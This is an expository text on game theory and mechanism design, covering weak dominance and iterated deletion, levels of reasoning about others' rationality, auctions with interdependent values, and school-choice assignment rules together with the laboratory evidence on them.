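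We could settle the order by always deleting every weakly dominated strategy at once, as in the group guessing game. But it is still unclear what beliefs would justify the later rounds. If Ann is certain that everyone else in a large group will choose 66, then 60 wins as surely as 44, so she has no reason to avoid 60. To rule out 60, she has to treat every choice up to 66⅔ as possible, while being certain that nobody will choose a higher number. That certainty conflicts with caution, which was supposed to mean that she excludes nothing.

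Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, showed that this tension can become a contradiction. This is in essence one of his examples:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Up weakly dominates Down for Ann, but the two differ only if Bob plays Right. Suppose it is common knowledge that each player avoids exactly the strategies that are weakly dominated given what the other might do. If Bob might play Right, Ann will play Up. Bob knows this, so he will play only Left. But if Ann knows that, Down is as good as Up for her and she might play either, in which case Bob might play Right. So no account of what each player might do is consistent with the assumption.

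Iterated deletion nevertheless gives a definite answer in this game. It removes Down, then Right, and leaves Up and Left. The possibility of Right being played was the only reason to remove Down, but the procedure doesn't restore Down after removing Right.

Samuelson found that even when both players have weakly dominant strategies, common knowledge that they avoid dominated strategies need not lead them to play the dominant ones. In the second-price auction, for example, if Ann knows that Bob will bid 5, she has no reason to prefer a truthful bid of 8 to a bid of 6. This problem does not arise in the two-player guessing game, because zero is the only best response to zero.

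One could object that Ann can keep playing Up in Samuelson's game, since she doesn't have to consider Down just because it has become harmless. Samuelson replied that we would then need another reason to exclude Down, and that he wanted to know what follows just from assuming that players avoid dominated strategies.

### Unlikely without being impossible

*Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) resolves the contradiction with a ranked list of conjectures, like the one that lets a bidder be cautious and still all but certain of her rival's bid. In Samuelson's game, Ann's first conjecture is that Bob will play Left. Her second conjecture, that he will play Right, breaks the tie in favor of Up. She considers Right infinitely less likely than Left but doesn't rule it out.

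Brandenburger and colleagues say that Ann *assumes* that Bob is rational if she considers it infinitely more likely that he is rational than that he is not. Levels build up as before, so at the next level she also assumes that Bob both is rational and assumes that she is. Their main theorem covers models that include every possible cautious belief and at least one incautious one. In such a model, if players are rational and assume each other's rationality up to level *m*, the strategies they can use are exactly those that survive *m* + 1 rounds of deletion, where each round removes every weakly dominated strategy.

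This justifies any finite number of rounds of deletion, which is enough because deletion in a finite game always ends after finitely many rounds. But the same paper proves that, under a continuity condition, nobody in such a model can satisfy all the levels at once unless the game is trivial. Each new level requires Ann to rank a smaller set of possibilities above all the others, and her list of conjectures is finite, so she eventually runs out of ranks. So no single condition of this kind justifies iterated deletion in every game.

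All the levels can hold at once in a model that leaves out some beliefs, perhaps because the players' shared history makes those beliefs implausible. But the players may then choose strategies that iterated deletion would remove.

In *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, De Vito (2025) extends this approach to games in which players move one after another. He replaces the ranked lists with infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Ann *cautiously believes* that Bob's strategy belongs to some set if she considers each strategy in the set infinitely more likely than all those outside it. She keeps this belief as long as his moves are consistent with it. De Vito proves that repeated reasoning of this kind leads to the strategies that survive iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. He has yet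 to work out exactly what players must believe about each other's beliefs to reason this way.

A more modest approach applies caution only once. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* considers players who are almost certain, at every level, that everyone is cautious and rational. This justifies one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by any number of rounds of deleting strictly dominated ones. That is enough to reach Up and Left in Samuelson's game, but in a large-group guessing game with decimals it rules out little beyond the numbers above 66⅔.

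### How many steps people take

Games in which every step depends on strict dominance are useful for measuring how far people reason about each other's rationality. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used four-player *ring games* of this kind. The payoff of each of the first three players depends on their own action and the next player's. Player 4's payoff depends on his own action and player 1's, but he has a strictly dominant action, so he can ignore what player 1 does.

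Player 3 can work out her best action if she believes that player 4 is rational. Player 2 must believe that player 3 is rational and that player 3 believes player 4 is rational. Player 1 must believe that player 2 is rational and holds these beliefs about player 3.

Each participant took all four positions in two ring games, making eight decisions. The two games differed only in player 4's payoffs, which changed his dominant action. In position 3, participants should respond to this change if they believe that others are rational, but otherwise have no reason to. In positions 2 and 1, only people with further layers of belief should respond. Kneeland could therefore estimate how many layers each person used without assuming how they expected irrational players to behave.

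| Order of rationality | Requirement | Participants who met it |
|---|---|---|
| First | is rational | 93% |
| Second | also believes that others are rational | 71% |
| Third | also believes that others believe this | 44% |
| Fourth or higher | has at least one further layer of belief | 22% |

Each row includes the people in the rows below it, so 27% of participants met the second order but not the third.

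The 93% is far higher than the 10% of Grosskopf and Nagel's students who chose zero in their first two-player round. Participants in a ring game can find player 4's dominant action by comparing numbers in a payoff table, but in the guessing game they must work out the payoffs from a rule about averages. The difference in results supports Chou and colleagues' view that many people who miss a dominant strategy have not understood the game.

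Someone who stops at the second order in a ring game may be unable to reason further, or may doubt that the others do. The percentages don't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, four orders of rationality support at most four rounds of deletion, and in a large-group guessing game four rounds leave every number up to 19.8. A player who could follow the argument to zero but knew that few others would should choose a positive number.

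## Offers and auctions that need limited knowledge of the other side

Some games require much less reasoning about other people than a large guessing game does. A seller who names one final price, for example, has to think about what the buyer wants but not about what the buyer believes.

### One final offer

Suppose Ann owns a painting worth $200 to her. She names a price, and Bob either buys at that price or leaves. His weakly dominant strategy is to accept any price below his value and refuse any price above it. He doesn't need to know what the painting is worth to Ann or why she chose her price.

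Ann has no dominant price. If the painting is worth 0.9 to Bob, she would like to ask just under 0.9, and if it is worth 0.5 to him, just under 0.5. Suppose she thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If she asks *p* and Bob follows his dominant plan, she sells with probability 1 − *p*, so her expected profit is

(*p* − 0.2)(1 − *p*).

The derivative is 1.2 − 2*p*, so her best price is 0.6. She then sells 40% of the time and makes 0.16 on average. If she wrongly thought that Bob's value could be anything up to 1.6, she would ask 0.9 and make only 0.07.

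She also has to trust Bob to be rational. Suppose he plans to refuse any price above 0.3, however much he wants the painting. If Ann expects this, her best price is 0.3, and Bob loses nothing by keeping to his plan, so they are at a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. But his plan is weakly dominated. If Ann asks 0.6 for a painting worth 0.9 to him, he gives up a gain of 0.3 by refusing. She can ignore the threat if she is sure that he will act rationally once he hears her price.

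If Ann's offer is final, she doesn't need to know what Bob believes about her, because his reply doesn't depend on it. But if Bob expects a lower price next week, he may refuse 0.6 for a painting worth 0.7 to him, and Ann then has to work out what he expects her to do.

### Strategic simplicity

In a double auction, Ann and Bob each write down a price at the same time. If Bob's bid is at least Ann's asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Ann would like to ask exactly what Bob bids, as long as that is more than 0.2. But his bid depends on what he expects her to ask, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to bid, and so on. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, thinks inexperienced traders are unlikely to find the equilibrium by reasoning this way.

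Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, define a class of rules that avoid this regress. (Jiangtao Li is a different person from Shengwu Li, who defined obvious dominance.) Suppose Ann is certain that the other players avoid weakly dominated strategies, which may still leave them several to choose from. The rule is *strategically simple* if, for any preferences she might have and any probabilities she might assign to the other players' preferences, she has a strategy that is a best response whichever of their remaining strategies they choose. The same must be true of every other player.

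Every strategy-proof rule is strategically simple. The final offer is also strategically simple, because Bob has only one undominated plan and Ann can predict his reply from his value. In the double auction, Bob has many undominated bids and Ann's best price depends on which he chooses, so the auction is not strategically simple.

Börgers and Li's main theorem assumes that players may have any attitude to risk and any beliefs about each other's preferences. A rule is then strategically simple exactly when, for each possible list of the players' rankings of the outcomes, one player's choice determines the outcome as long as everyone uses only undominated strategies. They call this player a *local dictator*. If two players could both still affect the outcome, one of them might need to know which undominated strategy the other would choose, and she could not infer this from the other's ranking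 alone.

In the sale, Ann is the local dictator. Börgers and Li prove that when both sides are free to refuse, every strategically simple rule for trade between one buyer and one seller is equivalent to an offer of this kind, in which one side picks a price from a permitted list or declines to trade, and the other accepts or refuses.

More voting rules are possible if some players may need to predict others' preferences. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a vote can have three or more outcomes and voters may rank them in any way, only a dictatorship gives everyone a dominant strategy. Suppose instead that the members of a committee each rank options A, B and C, while the chair picks two of the options to compare. The option that more members prefer wins. Ranking truthfully is weakly dominant for the members. The chair has to predict their rankings, but she doesn't have to consider what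 they think of her or of each other. For example, suppose A is worth 1 to her, B 0.6 and C nothing, and she thinks A has a 50% chance of beating B and a 70% chance of beating C. She expects 0.8 from pairing A with B and 0.7 from pairing A with C, so she picks A and B.

Börgers and Li also found a strategically simple rule that treats two voters alike when there are three options. No strategy-proof rule can do this. A is the default and wins if either voter asks for it. Otherwise, each voter backs B or C with a weak or a strong vote. If they back different options, a strong vote beats a weak one, B wins if both votes are weak, and A wins if both are strong.

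Only a voter who ranks C first, B second and A last has no dominant strategy. If the other voter backs B, a weak vote for C gets her B, while a strong one gets her C if his vote is weak and A if it is strong. His vote will be weak if he ranks A last and strong if he ranks C last, so she only has to judge how likely each ranking is. If both vote strongly, they end up with A even though they both prefer B.

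Experiments show that people often miss dominant strategies, so it may seem optimistic to expect them to count on someone else playing one. Börgers and Li reply that a designer can explain the reasoning briefly and persuasively, even to participants who would not have found it themselves. Kneeland's ring games also suggest that many people can reason this way, since most of her participants relied on others being rational.

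### What it costs to insist on dominance

Börgers and Li cite a result by Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson on trade between one buyer and one seller. If nobody can be forced to trade at a loss and no outsider adds or removes money, the only trading rules that give each trader a dominant strategy are posted prices. Under a posted price, a third party sets the price, perhaps at random, without using anything the traders know, and the buyer and seller trade if both agree.

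If Bob could lower the price by reporting a lower value and still get the painting, he would have a reason to lie, so the price can't depend on his report. For the same reason, it can't depend on Ann's. With outside money, Bob could pay the value Ann reported and Ann could receive the value Bob reported, and both would do best to report truthfully. But if the painting is worth 0.2 to Ann and 0.7 to Bob, Bob pays 0.2 and Ann receives 0.7, so someone else has to contribute 0.5. Vickrey's scheme for a public purchasing agency had the same kind of shortfall.

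The table shows what different rules achieve if Ann's and Bob's values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The gain from a trade is the difference between the two values.

| Rule | Average gain from trade |
|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade happens | 0.167 |
| Double auction, best-known equilibrium | 0.141 |
| Final offer by Ann | 0.125 |
| Posted price of 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Posted price of 0.8 | 0.080 |

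In this equilibrium of the double auction, Ann asks ¼ plus two thirds of her value, and Bob bids 1/12 plus two thirds of his. They trade if the painting is worth at least ¼ more to him than to her. Only full efficiency gives larger gains in the table, but Ann and Bob need accurate beliefs about each other's plans to play this equilibrium.

Here, Ann's offer does no better than a posted price of 0.5. But whoever posts that price must know enough about the traders to choose it, while Ann can base her offer on what she knows about Bob. Börgers and Li suggest combining the two in a *price cap*, where the third party sets a maximum price and Ann may ask for less. If the cap is 0.8 and the painting is worth 0.2 to Ann, she lowers the price to 0.6, which is better for her and no worse for Bob. Replacing a posted price of 0.8 with a cap of 0.8 raises the average gain from 0.080 to 0.125.

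A cautious designer may not want to rely on this. Asking for the full 0.8 is undominated, because it pays off if Bob's value is high. Yamashita (2015), in *Implementation in Weakly Undominated Strategies*, looked for the best result a designer can guarantee by assuming only that people avoid weakly dominated strategies. Under certain conditions, a posted price is optimal for trade between two people, and a second-price auction is optimal when bidders have private values, so the designer can require dominant strategies without weakening the guarantee.

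The designer also still needs information when buyers have dominant strategies. In *Stable Mechanisms*, Feng and Liu (2026) consider a seller who doesn't know how much buyers are willing to pay and learns only from what happens under the rule she uses. From a posted price, she learns only what share of buyers value the product above that price. Feng and Liu show that a price can persist, even if a little more information leaks out, exactly when it earns at least as much as nearby prices. Suppose the product costs nothing to make, 60% of buyers value it at about $10, and the other 40% at about $30. A price near $10 can persist, although a price near $30 would earn about $12 per potential buyer instead of $10. If revenue has only one peak as the price varies, the seller can't get stuck at a less profitable price in this way.

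### When a rival's information affects the value

So far, Ann and Bob have each known what the painting was worth to them. Suppose instead that they bid in a second-price auction for the right to drill for oil, and each has tested a different part of the site. Ann's test result, or signal, is *s* and Bob's is *t*. The rights are worth *s* + α*t* to her and *t* + α*s* to him, where α is between 0 and 1. The values are private if α is 0 and *interdependent* if α is above 0. If α is 1, the rights have a *common value*, the same for both bidders.

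Suppose Bob bids (1 + α)*t*. If Ann wins, she pays this amount for rights worth *s* + α*t*, so she gains *s* − *t*. She therefore wants to win when her signal is higher than Bob's and lose when it is lower, which she can do by bidding (1 + α)*s*. The same argument applies to Bob, so these plans form an ex post equilibrium. Neither bidder would want to change their bid after learning the other's signal, and neither has to know which signals are likely.

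But (1 + α)*s* is not a dominant bid. Suppose α is 1, Ann's signal is 5 and Bob's is 2. In equilibrium, she bids 10, he bids 4, and she pays 4 for rights worth 7. If he bids 8 instead, she pays 8 for the same rights and loses 1, so any bid below 8 would have been better for her.

If Bob had followed the equilibrium plan, a bid of 8 would have meant that his signal was 4 and the rights were worth 9 to Ann. She loses money because his signal is not the one her plan assumes for that bid. If she knew that he bid *k* times his signal, she could infer a signal of *m*/*k* from a bid of *m*. Winning at that price would gain her 5 + *m*/*k* − *m*, which is positive when *m* is below 5*k*/(*k* − 1).

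| Bob bids | Ann's best bid with a signal of 5 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times his signal | 15 |
| twice his signal | 10 |
| 4 times his signal | 6.67 |

In an ex post equilibrium, then, players don't need to know each other's types, but they do need to know each other's plans.

Under private values, this difference disappears when the rules ask people to report their types and truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium. Any report Bob makes, true or false, is one that some type of his would make truthfully, and Ann's best response to that type is to report truthfully. Bob's actual type affects her only through his report, so the truth is also her best response when he lies. Truthful reporting is therefore dominant, at least in the looser sense. Other ex post equilibria can still involve dominated strategies, as some do in the second-price auction.

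### Coordinating on a plan

In *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, Chung and Ely (2019) point out that an ex post equilibrium "presumes considerable coordination", because players usually have many to choose from. When α is 1, for example, Ann could bid three times her signal and Bob 1.5 times his, and each plan would be a best response to the other whatever the signals are.

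When α is below 1, the rights can go to the wrong bidder. Suppose α is ½ and signals run from 0 to 10. Both bidders bid 1.5 times their signal, as in the original plan, unless their signal is between 4 and 5. In that range, Ann bids 5 + *s*/2 and Bob bids 4 + *t*/2. This is also an ex post equilibrium, but Ann now wins whenever both signals are in the range. If Ann's signal is 4.2 and Bob's is 4.8, she bids 7.1 and he bids 6.4, so she wins rights that are worth 6.6 to her and 6.9 to him. Inefficient equilibria of the second-price auction always involve dominated strategies when values are private, but they need not here.

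*Second-Price Auctions with Asymmetric Payoffs* (Avery and Kagel, 1997) tested the case where α is 1. Pairs of participants, mostly economics undergraduates, bid for an object worth the sum of their two signals, each between $1 and $4. In the symmetric equilibrium, each bidder bids twice their own signal and the winner never loses money. In the experiment, winners lost money in 40% of auctions with inexperienced bidders and in 29% with bidders who had taken part before.

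Many participants seem to have bid close to the object's expected value given their own signal, which is the signal plus $2.50. They ignored what winning implied about the other person's signal. Economists call the resulting losses the *winner's curse*. A bidder who wins against a rival who bids this expected value gains her own signal minus $2.50, whatever the rival's signal is. With a signal of $2, she would lose 50 cents by winning, so she should avoid it. But if she followed the symmetric equilibrium and bid $4, she would win whenever the rival's signal was below $1.50. The equilibrium plan is therefore a poor choice against ordinary participants.

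Avery and Kagel also ran auctions in which both bidders knew that the object was worth $1 more to one of them. In theory, even a tiny advantage lets that bidder win every time, because the other bids much lower to avoid overpaying. In practice, inexperienced bidders with the advantage won 62% of auctions, and experienced ones won 71%.

### Beliefs of every order

Designing a rule that works in Bayesian Nash equilibrium normally requires knowing what the players believe about each other's types, about each other's beliefs, and so on. In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) asked when a rule that works for all such beliefs must also have an ex post equilibrium that gives the intended outcomes.

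If truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium, it is an equilibrium whatever the players believe about each other's types, because a report that is best in every case is also best on average. The converse also holds, because a player could be certain that the others have any particular combination of types. For truthful reporting to be an equilibrium under all such beliefs, it has to be a best response for each combination.

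The second argument assumes that the outcome depends only on the players' preferences and information about value, not on their beliefs about each other. Bergemann and Morris show that the two requirements are equivalent if the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of preferences and information, or if money matters equally to everyone at every level of wealth and the designer can set payments freely. The requirements can differ if payments have to balance, as in a sale without outside money.

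For instance, the price in Ann's final offer depends on her belief about Bob's value. Strategic simplicity allows this, but the price can't also depend on her beliefs about his beliefs. Players still have to expect something of each other's behavior. In an ex post equilibrium, they expect the others to follow particular plans, while under strategic simplicity they expect only that the others will avoid weakly dominated plans.

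### Bidders with superior information

A bidder can have a dominant strategy without private values if she is well enough informed. Einy, Haimanko and colleagues (2000), in *Information Advantage and Dominant Strategies in Second-Price Auctions*, proved that a bidder in a common-value auction has one exactly when she can predict the value as well as she could with everyone's information combined. Her dominant strategy is then to bid the expected value given what she knows. Her rivals may know things she doesn't, as long as these would not improve her estimate.

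Suppose drilling rights are equally likely to be worth 0 or 20, and only Bob knows which. He can bid the true value without predicting Ann's bid, because nothing she knows could change his estimate.

Ann, who knows only that the rights are worth 10 on average, has no dominant bid. If Bob bids 9 for worthless rights and 25 for valuable ones, a bid of 10 wins only the worthless rights, so she should bid less than 9. If he bids 0 and 15, she should bid more than 15. Bidding 9 for worthless rights would be foolish of Bob, but a dominant bid has to do at least as well as any other bid even when he bids foolishly.

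When the best-informed bidder uses his dominant strategy, nobody else can profit. Ann can beat Bob's truthful bid only by paying at least what the rights are worth. But Bob may not bid truthfully in every equilibrium. In one, he always bids 0 and Ann always bids 20, so she pays nothing for rights worth 10 on average. The published version, *Dominant strategies, superior information, and winner's curse in second-price auctions* (2002), adds that having a dominant strategy is also equivalent to being immune to the winner's curse.

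### Getting there by deletion

Without superior information, bidders may still reach the ex post equilibrium by reasoning about each other's rationality. Chung and Ely studied when iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies leads to this equilibrium. With two bidders, it does so if each bidder's signal affects their own value more than it affects the other's, which here means α is below 1.

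Suppose again that α is ½ and signals run from 0 to 10. Ann's signal is 4, so her equilibrium bid is 6. The rights are worth between 4 and 9 to her, so she can rule out bids outside that range. Bob can similarly rule out bids below his own signal. If Ann knows this, she knows that a bid of *m* from him means his signal is at most *m*, and that the rights are worth at most 4 + *m*/2 to her. This is less than *m* when *m* is above 8, so she shouldn't bid more than 8. Bob can reason the same way, which gives Ann a better lower limit, and so on.

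| Round | Ann's lowest remaining bid | Ann's highest remaining bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 8 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 6.40 |
| 5 | 5.82 | 6.40 |
| 6 | 5.82 | 6.10 |

The limits converge on 6. Each round of deletion requires another layer of belief about rationality. Most of Kneeland's participants fell short of four layers, but four rounds bring Ann fairly close to 6. If α is 1, the process stops after the first round. Avery and Kagel show that it then rules out no bid between the lowest and highest values the object could have, given the bidder's signal. *Dominance Solvability of Second-Price Auctions with Differential Information* identifies a class of common-value auctions in which deletion does work, and in which better-informed bidders benefit from their extra information.

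For three or more bidders, Chung and Ely considered a version of the auction in which bidders report their signals and the winner pays what the object would be worth to her if her signal had been just high enough to win. In their example, a bidder's value is *a* times her own signal plus the sum of the others' signals. The efficient ex post equilibrium exists if *a* is at least 1, but with *n* bidders, iterated deletion leads to it only if *a* is greater than *n* − 1, which means a bidder's own signal must matter more to her than all the others' combined. Chung and Ely could not rule out that allowing more complicated messages would do better, because they also found a problem that iterated deletion solves only if people can send messages other than their types.

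McLean and Postlewaite (2024), in *Information Requirements for Mechanism Design*, try instead to bring an auction close to private values. In their model, an oil tract is worth a personal amount to each bidder plus a common amount, which is either high or low. Each bidder has an imperfect test of whether the common amount is high or low. Bidders first report their test results, and those who gave the majority answer enter a second-price auction. There is also a small chance that one of them, chosen at random, simply gets the tract.

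If there are many bidders and they report honestly, the majority answer nearly always reveals the common amount, so the remaining bidders differ mainly in their personal values. Someone who lies about her test result is likely to end up in the minority and leave with nothing. Bidders need to know only roughly how accurate the tests are and that the others will avoid weakly dominated bids in the auction. But they must also expect the others to report honestly, and McLean and Postlewaite do not rule out less desirable outcomes.

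## School places: the same preferences under two assignment rules

Cities that let families choose among public schools can't sell places at the popular ones, so they ask families to rank the schools and use a fixed rule to assign places from the rankings. When too many students want a school, it admits them in a priority order, which may depend on where they live, whether a sibling already attends, or a lottery. The rule determines whether a family has to predict how others will rank the schools.

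Suppose Ann, Bob and Matt are applying to schools A, B and C, which have one place each.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's preferences** | A | B | C |
| **Bob's preferences** | A | B | C |
| **Matt's preferences** | B | C | A |
| **Priorities at A** | Bob | Ann | Matt |
| **Priorities at B** | Ann | Matt | Bob |
| **Priorities at C** | Ann | Bob | Matt |

### Immediate acceptance

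Under *immediate acceptance*, often called the Boston rule, each school begins with the students who ranked it first. It admits them in order of priority until it has no places left, and these admissions are final. Students without a place then apply to their second choice, which can offer only its remaining places, and so on down their lists.

If all three rank truthfully, Ann and Bob apply to A, which admits Bob, and Matt applies to B, which admits him. Ann then applies to B. She has priority over Matt there, but he already has the place, so she ends up at C.

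She would have got school B by ranking it first. Whether that is a good idea depends on Bob. The table shows which school she gets if Matt ranks B first.

| Bob ranks first | Ann ranks A first | Ann ranks B first |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | B |
| B or C | A | B |

Suppose A is worth 10 to Ann, B is worth 7 and C is worth nothing. If she thinks Bob will rank A first with probability *q*, she expects 10(1 − *q*) from ranking A first and gets 7 for certain from ranking B first. She should rank A first only if *q* is below 30%. If B were worth 4 to her, the threshold would be 60%, so she needs to know how much she prefers A as well as what Bob will do. She also has to think about Matt, because if he ranks C first, B will still have a place in the second round and she can safely rank A first.

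If Ann ranks B first and the others are truthful, Bob gets A, Ann gets B and Matt gets C. These lists form a Nash equilibrium, and the assignment is *stable*, which means that no student prefers a school that has an empty place or has admitted someone with lower priority. Haluk Ergin and Tayfun Sönmez proved in 2006 that when students know each other's preferences and the priorities, every Nash equilibrium under immediate acceptance gives a stable assignment. This example has only one stable assignment, but Ann helps produce it only if she predicts Bob's list well enough.

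### Deferred acceptance

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed *deferred acceptance* in 1962. Each student applies to her first choice, and each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists. Each school compares new applicants with those it already holds, and may reject someone it held earlier. Admissions become final only when there are no more rejections.

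With truthful lists, the first round looks the same as before, with A holding Bob and B holding Matt. Ann then applies to B, which prefers her to Matt and rejects him. Matt then applies to C and stays there. Ann gets B without having to hide her preference for A.

Truthful ranking is a dominant strategy for every student under this rule. Ann's application to A can't hurt her, even if it pushes out another student who then competes with her for B. With everyone else's lists fixed, a school is *open* to Ann if she would get it by listing it alone. Any list gets her the highest-ranked open school on it, so a truthful list gets her the open school she likes most.

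The proof uses two known facts about assignments that are stable under the lists students submit. Deferred acceptance gives each student the best school she gets in any stable assignment, and every stable assignment gives places to the same students.

Suppose first that Ann's list gets her school *S*. If she listed only *S*, the same assignment would still be stable, so deferred acceptance would still give her *S*. Any school she gets is therefore open.

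Now suppose that *S* is open and on her list, but she gets a school lower on the list or no place. Then *S* and every school above it rejected her. If she had ended her list at *S*, she would have no place, and the resulting assignment would also be stable if she had listed *S* alone. But *S* is open, so another stable assignment for that one-school list gives her a place. This contradicts the second fact.

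Ann's list therefore only determines which school she gets from a set she can't change, so she should rank the schools in her true order. If Bob and Matt are truthful, the set is B and C. If Bob ranks C first instead, the set also includes A. Ann doesn't need to know which set she faces.

This is dominance in the looser sense, because some lists always do equally well. Bob has top priority at A, so he gets it whenever he ranks it first, however he orders the other two schools.

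### Where truthful ranking stops being dominant

The argument assumes that Ann can list every school she would accept. If the city allows only one, she gets nothing by listing A and gets B by listing B, so she has to predict what Bob will do. *Information Acquisition and Provision in School Choice* (Chen and He, 2020) reports that students in New York City could rank up to 12 of nearly 700 high school programs. A student who would accept more than 12 programs has no reason to rank the ones she lists in a false order, but she has to judge her chances when choosing which to list.

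Who applies to whom also matters. If schools make the offers and students provisionally hold them, a student can sometimes gain by misreporting.

Ann may also dislike being turned down by her first choice, whichever school she ends up at. If she is nearly sure that A will reject her, she may then prefer to rank B first. Meisner shows that such misreporting can persist however small this dislike is. As with the spiteful bidder in the second-price auction, the rule is the same, but her payoffs differ from those the proof assumes.

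Finally, Ann may not know her own preferences. If other parents have visited a school and she has not, she may learn something about its quality from its popularity. She then has a reason to find out what other parents want, whatever the assignment rule, just as a bidder for oil rights has a reason to want to see a rival's survey.

### Boston's reform

Boston used immediate acceptance until 2005, when its school committee voted to replace it with deferred acceptance. One argument for the change was that the old rule favored informed families. If Ann knew that Bob was likely to take A, she would rank B first and get it. If she didn't know this and ranked the schools in order of preference, she would end up at C. Under deferred acceptance she would get B in both cases.

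Laboratory evidence helped persuade officials. Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez had 36 participants at a time compete for 36 places at seven schools. Each participant knew how much she would earn from a place at each school and which one was her district school, where she had priority, but nothing about the others' preferences. Under immediate acceptance, 60% to 75% of participants ranked their district school higher than they actually preferred it, depending on how the experimenters set the preferences. Truthful lists were significantly more common under deferred acceptance.

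Families may also predict their chances badly. Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman surveyed households in New Haven, Connecticut, while the city still used immediate acceptance. They report in Microeconomic Insights' *Research lessons for practical school choice policy* that families were more likely to put their favorite school first if they thought they had a good chance of getting in, but their estimates were off by 30 to 40 percentage points on average. An error of that size could easily make Ann misjudge whether her chance is above her 30% threshold.

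Some people also find the task harder than others. *Protecting unsophisticated applicants in school choice through information disclosure* tested immediate acceptance in the laboratory. When participants could not see how many people had applied to each school in the past, those with higher cognitive ability earned significantly more than those with lower ability, and the two groups tended to end up at different schools.

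The old rule does have an advantage, because it lets students show how strongly they want a school. In Chen and He's experiment, school A is worth 100 points to each of three students and school C is worth nothing. School B is worth 110 to a student with probability one fifth, and 10 otherwise. The computer draws a lottery for priority after the students submit their lists. Suppose only Ann values B at 110. Under immediate acceptance, she ranks B first and is certain to get it if the others rank A first. Under deferred acceptance, she misses B whenever she comes last in the lottery, because the other two take A and B. Switching to deferred acceptance therefore lowers her average payoff from 110 to about 73, while each of the others gains less than 2 points on average.

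This advantage depends on students playing the equilibrium. Clayton Featherstone and Muriel Niederle found that when students had similar preferences, only 43% of lists under immediate acceptance matched the game's single equilibrium, while 80% of lists under deferred acceptance were truthful. When preferences were unrelated and truthful ranking was an equilibrium under both rules, 58% of lists were truthful under immediate acceptance and 66% under deferred acceptance. In that setting, immediate acceptance gave more efficient results.

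Many Chinese provinces assign university places by a compromise between the two rules. Applicants divide their lists into bands of several colleges. Admissions are provisional within a band and become final before the next band begins. Bands of one college each give immediate acceptance, and a single unlimited band gives deferred acceptance. In an experiment by Chen and Onur Kesten with two schools in each band, the share of truthful lists was between the shares under immediate and deferred acceptance. After Sichuan province adopted the banded system, students listed more colleges and more often put a prestigious one first.

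### Telling students about the others

If students followed their dominant strategies, information about other students would change their lists only under immediate acceptance. Pais and Pintér (2006), in *School Choice and Information*, tested this with 30 students in Barcelona. The students played in groups of five, as teachers competing for five posts at three schools, and earned €15, €9 or €3 for getting their first, second or third choice. The experiment used the two rules above and top trading cycles, the strategy-proof swapping rule, with teachers trading their priorities at schools instead of houses. The table gives the share of truthful lists.

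| What participants knew | Immediate acceptance | Deferred acceptance | Top trading cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own preferences | 87% | 80% | 97% |
| Also each school's favorite candidates | 33% | 60% | 63% |
| All preferences and priorities | 37% | 67% | 63% |

Information had the largest effect where it should have mattered, but truthful ranking also became less common under the two strategy-proof rules. Participants most often changed their rankings by moving up a school where they had priority. The extra information seems to have lowered their earnings under deferred acceptance, where groups earned 83% of the maximum possible when participants knew only their own preferences and 64% when they also knew the schools' favorite candidates.

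Everyone in this experiment played the rules in the same order and with increasing information, so tiredness or a wish to try something new could explain part of the drop. Pais and Pintér (2008), in *School choice and information*, avoided this problem by giving separate groups different rules and different amounts of information. Truthful lists were again most common among people who knew only their own preferences. With more information, about two thirds of lists were truthful under deferred acceptance.

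Andreoni and colleagues found the same pattern in second-price auctions, perhaps for the same reason. If Ann knows that Bob has priority at A and wants it, she can see that ranking B first probably won't leave her worse off.

But people also misreport when doing so leaves them worse off. In *Monkey see, monkey do*, Guillen and Hakimov (2014) had 180 participants in Berlin play top trading cycles, each against three computer players, for one place at each of four schools. Every participant submitted two lists at the same time. For the first, they knew the computers' preferences and that the computers would report them truthfully. For the second, they received one of four kinds of information.

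| Information for the second list | Truthful first list | Truthful second list |
|---|---|---|
| At least one computer misreports, in an unknown way | 74% | 43% |
| One computer's false list, which puts the participant's favorite out of reach | 59% | 28% |
| One computer's false list, which leaves the favorite within reach | 57% | 31% |
| The computers' true preferences, but not their lists | 63% | 46% |

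In the second row, participants could move their favorite school down their lists without losing anything. In the third row, doing so meant losing that school, but truthful lists were about as rare. Participants seem to have reacted to the news that someone was misreporting rather than to what it implied for them. Only 31% of participants were truthful both times, and they tended to score higher on a test of cognitive reflection. The published version, *Not quite the best response* (Guillen and Hakimov, 2016), concludes that most participants tried to find a best response to the others' behavior and failed.

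People may rank schools truthfully without knowing why they should. Pablo Guillen and Róbert Veszteg tested versions of deferred acceptance and top trading cycles in which the computer read each list from the bottom up, so the dominant strategy was to list the schools in reverse order of preference. Far fewer people did this than ranked truthfully under the ordinary rules, so some people who rank truthfully may just be copying down their preferences because they can't think of anything better.

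### Paying to learn about rivals

A student who understands that truthful ranking is dominant shouldn't pay to learn what her rivals want. Chen and He put a price on this information. Their companion article, *Information acquisition and provision in school choice* (2021), had shown that only immediate acceptance gives students a reason to learn others' preferences or the strength of their own.

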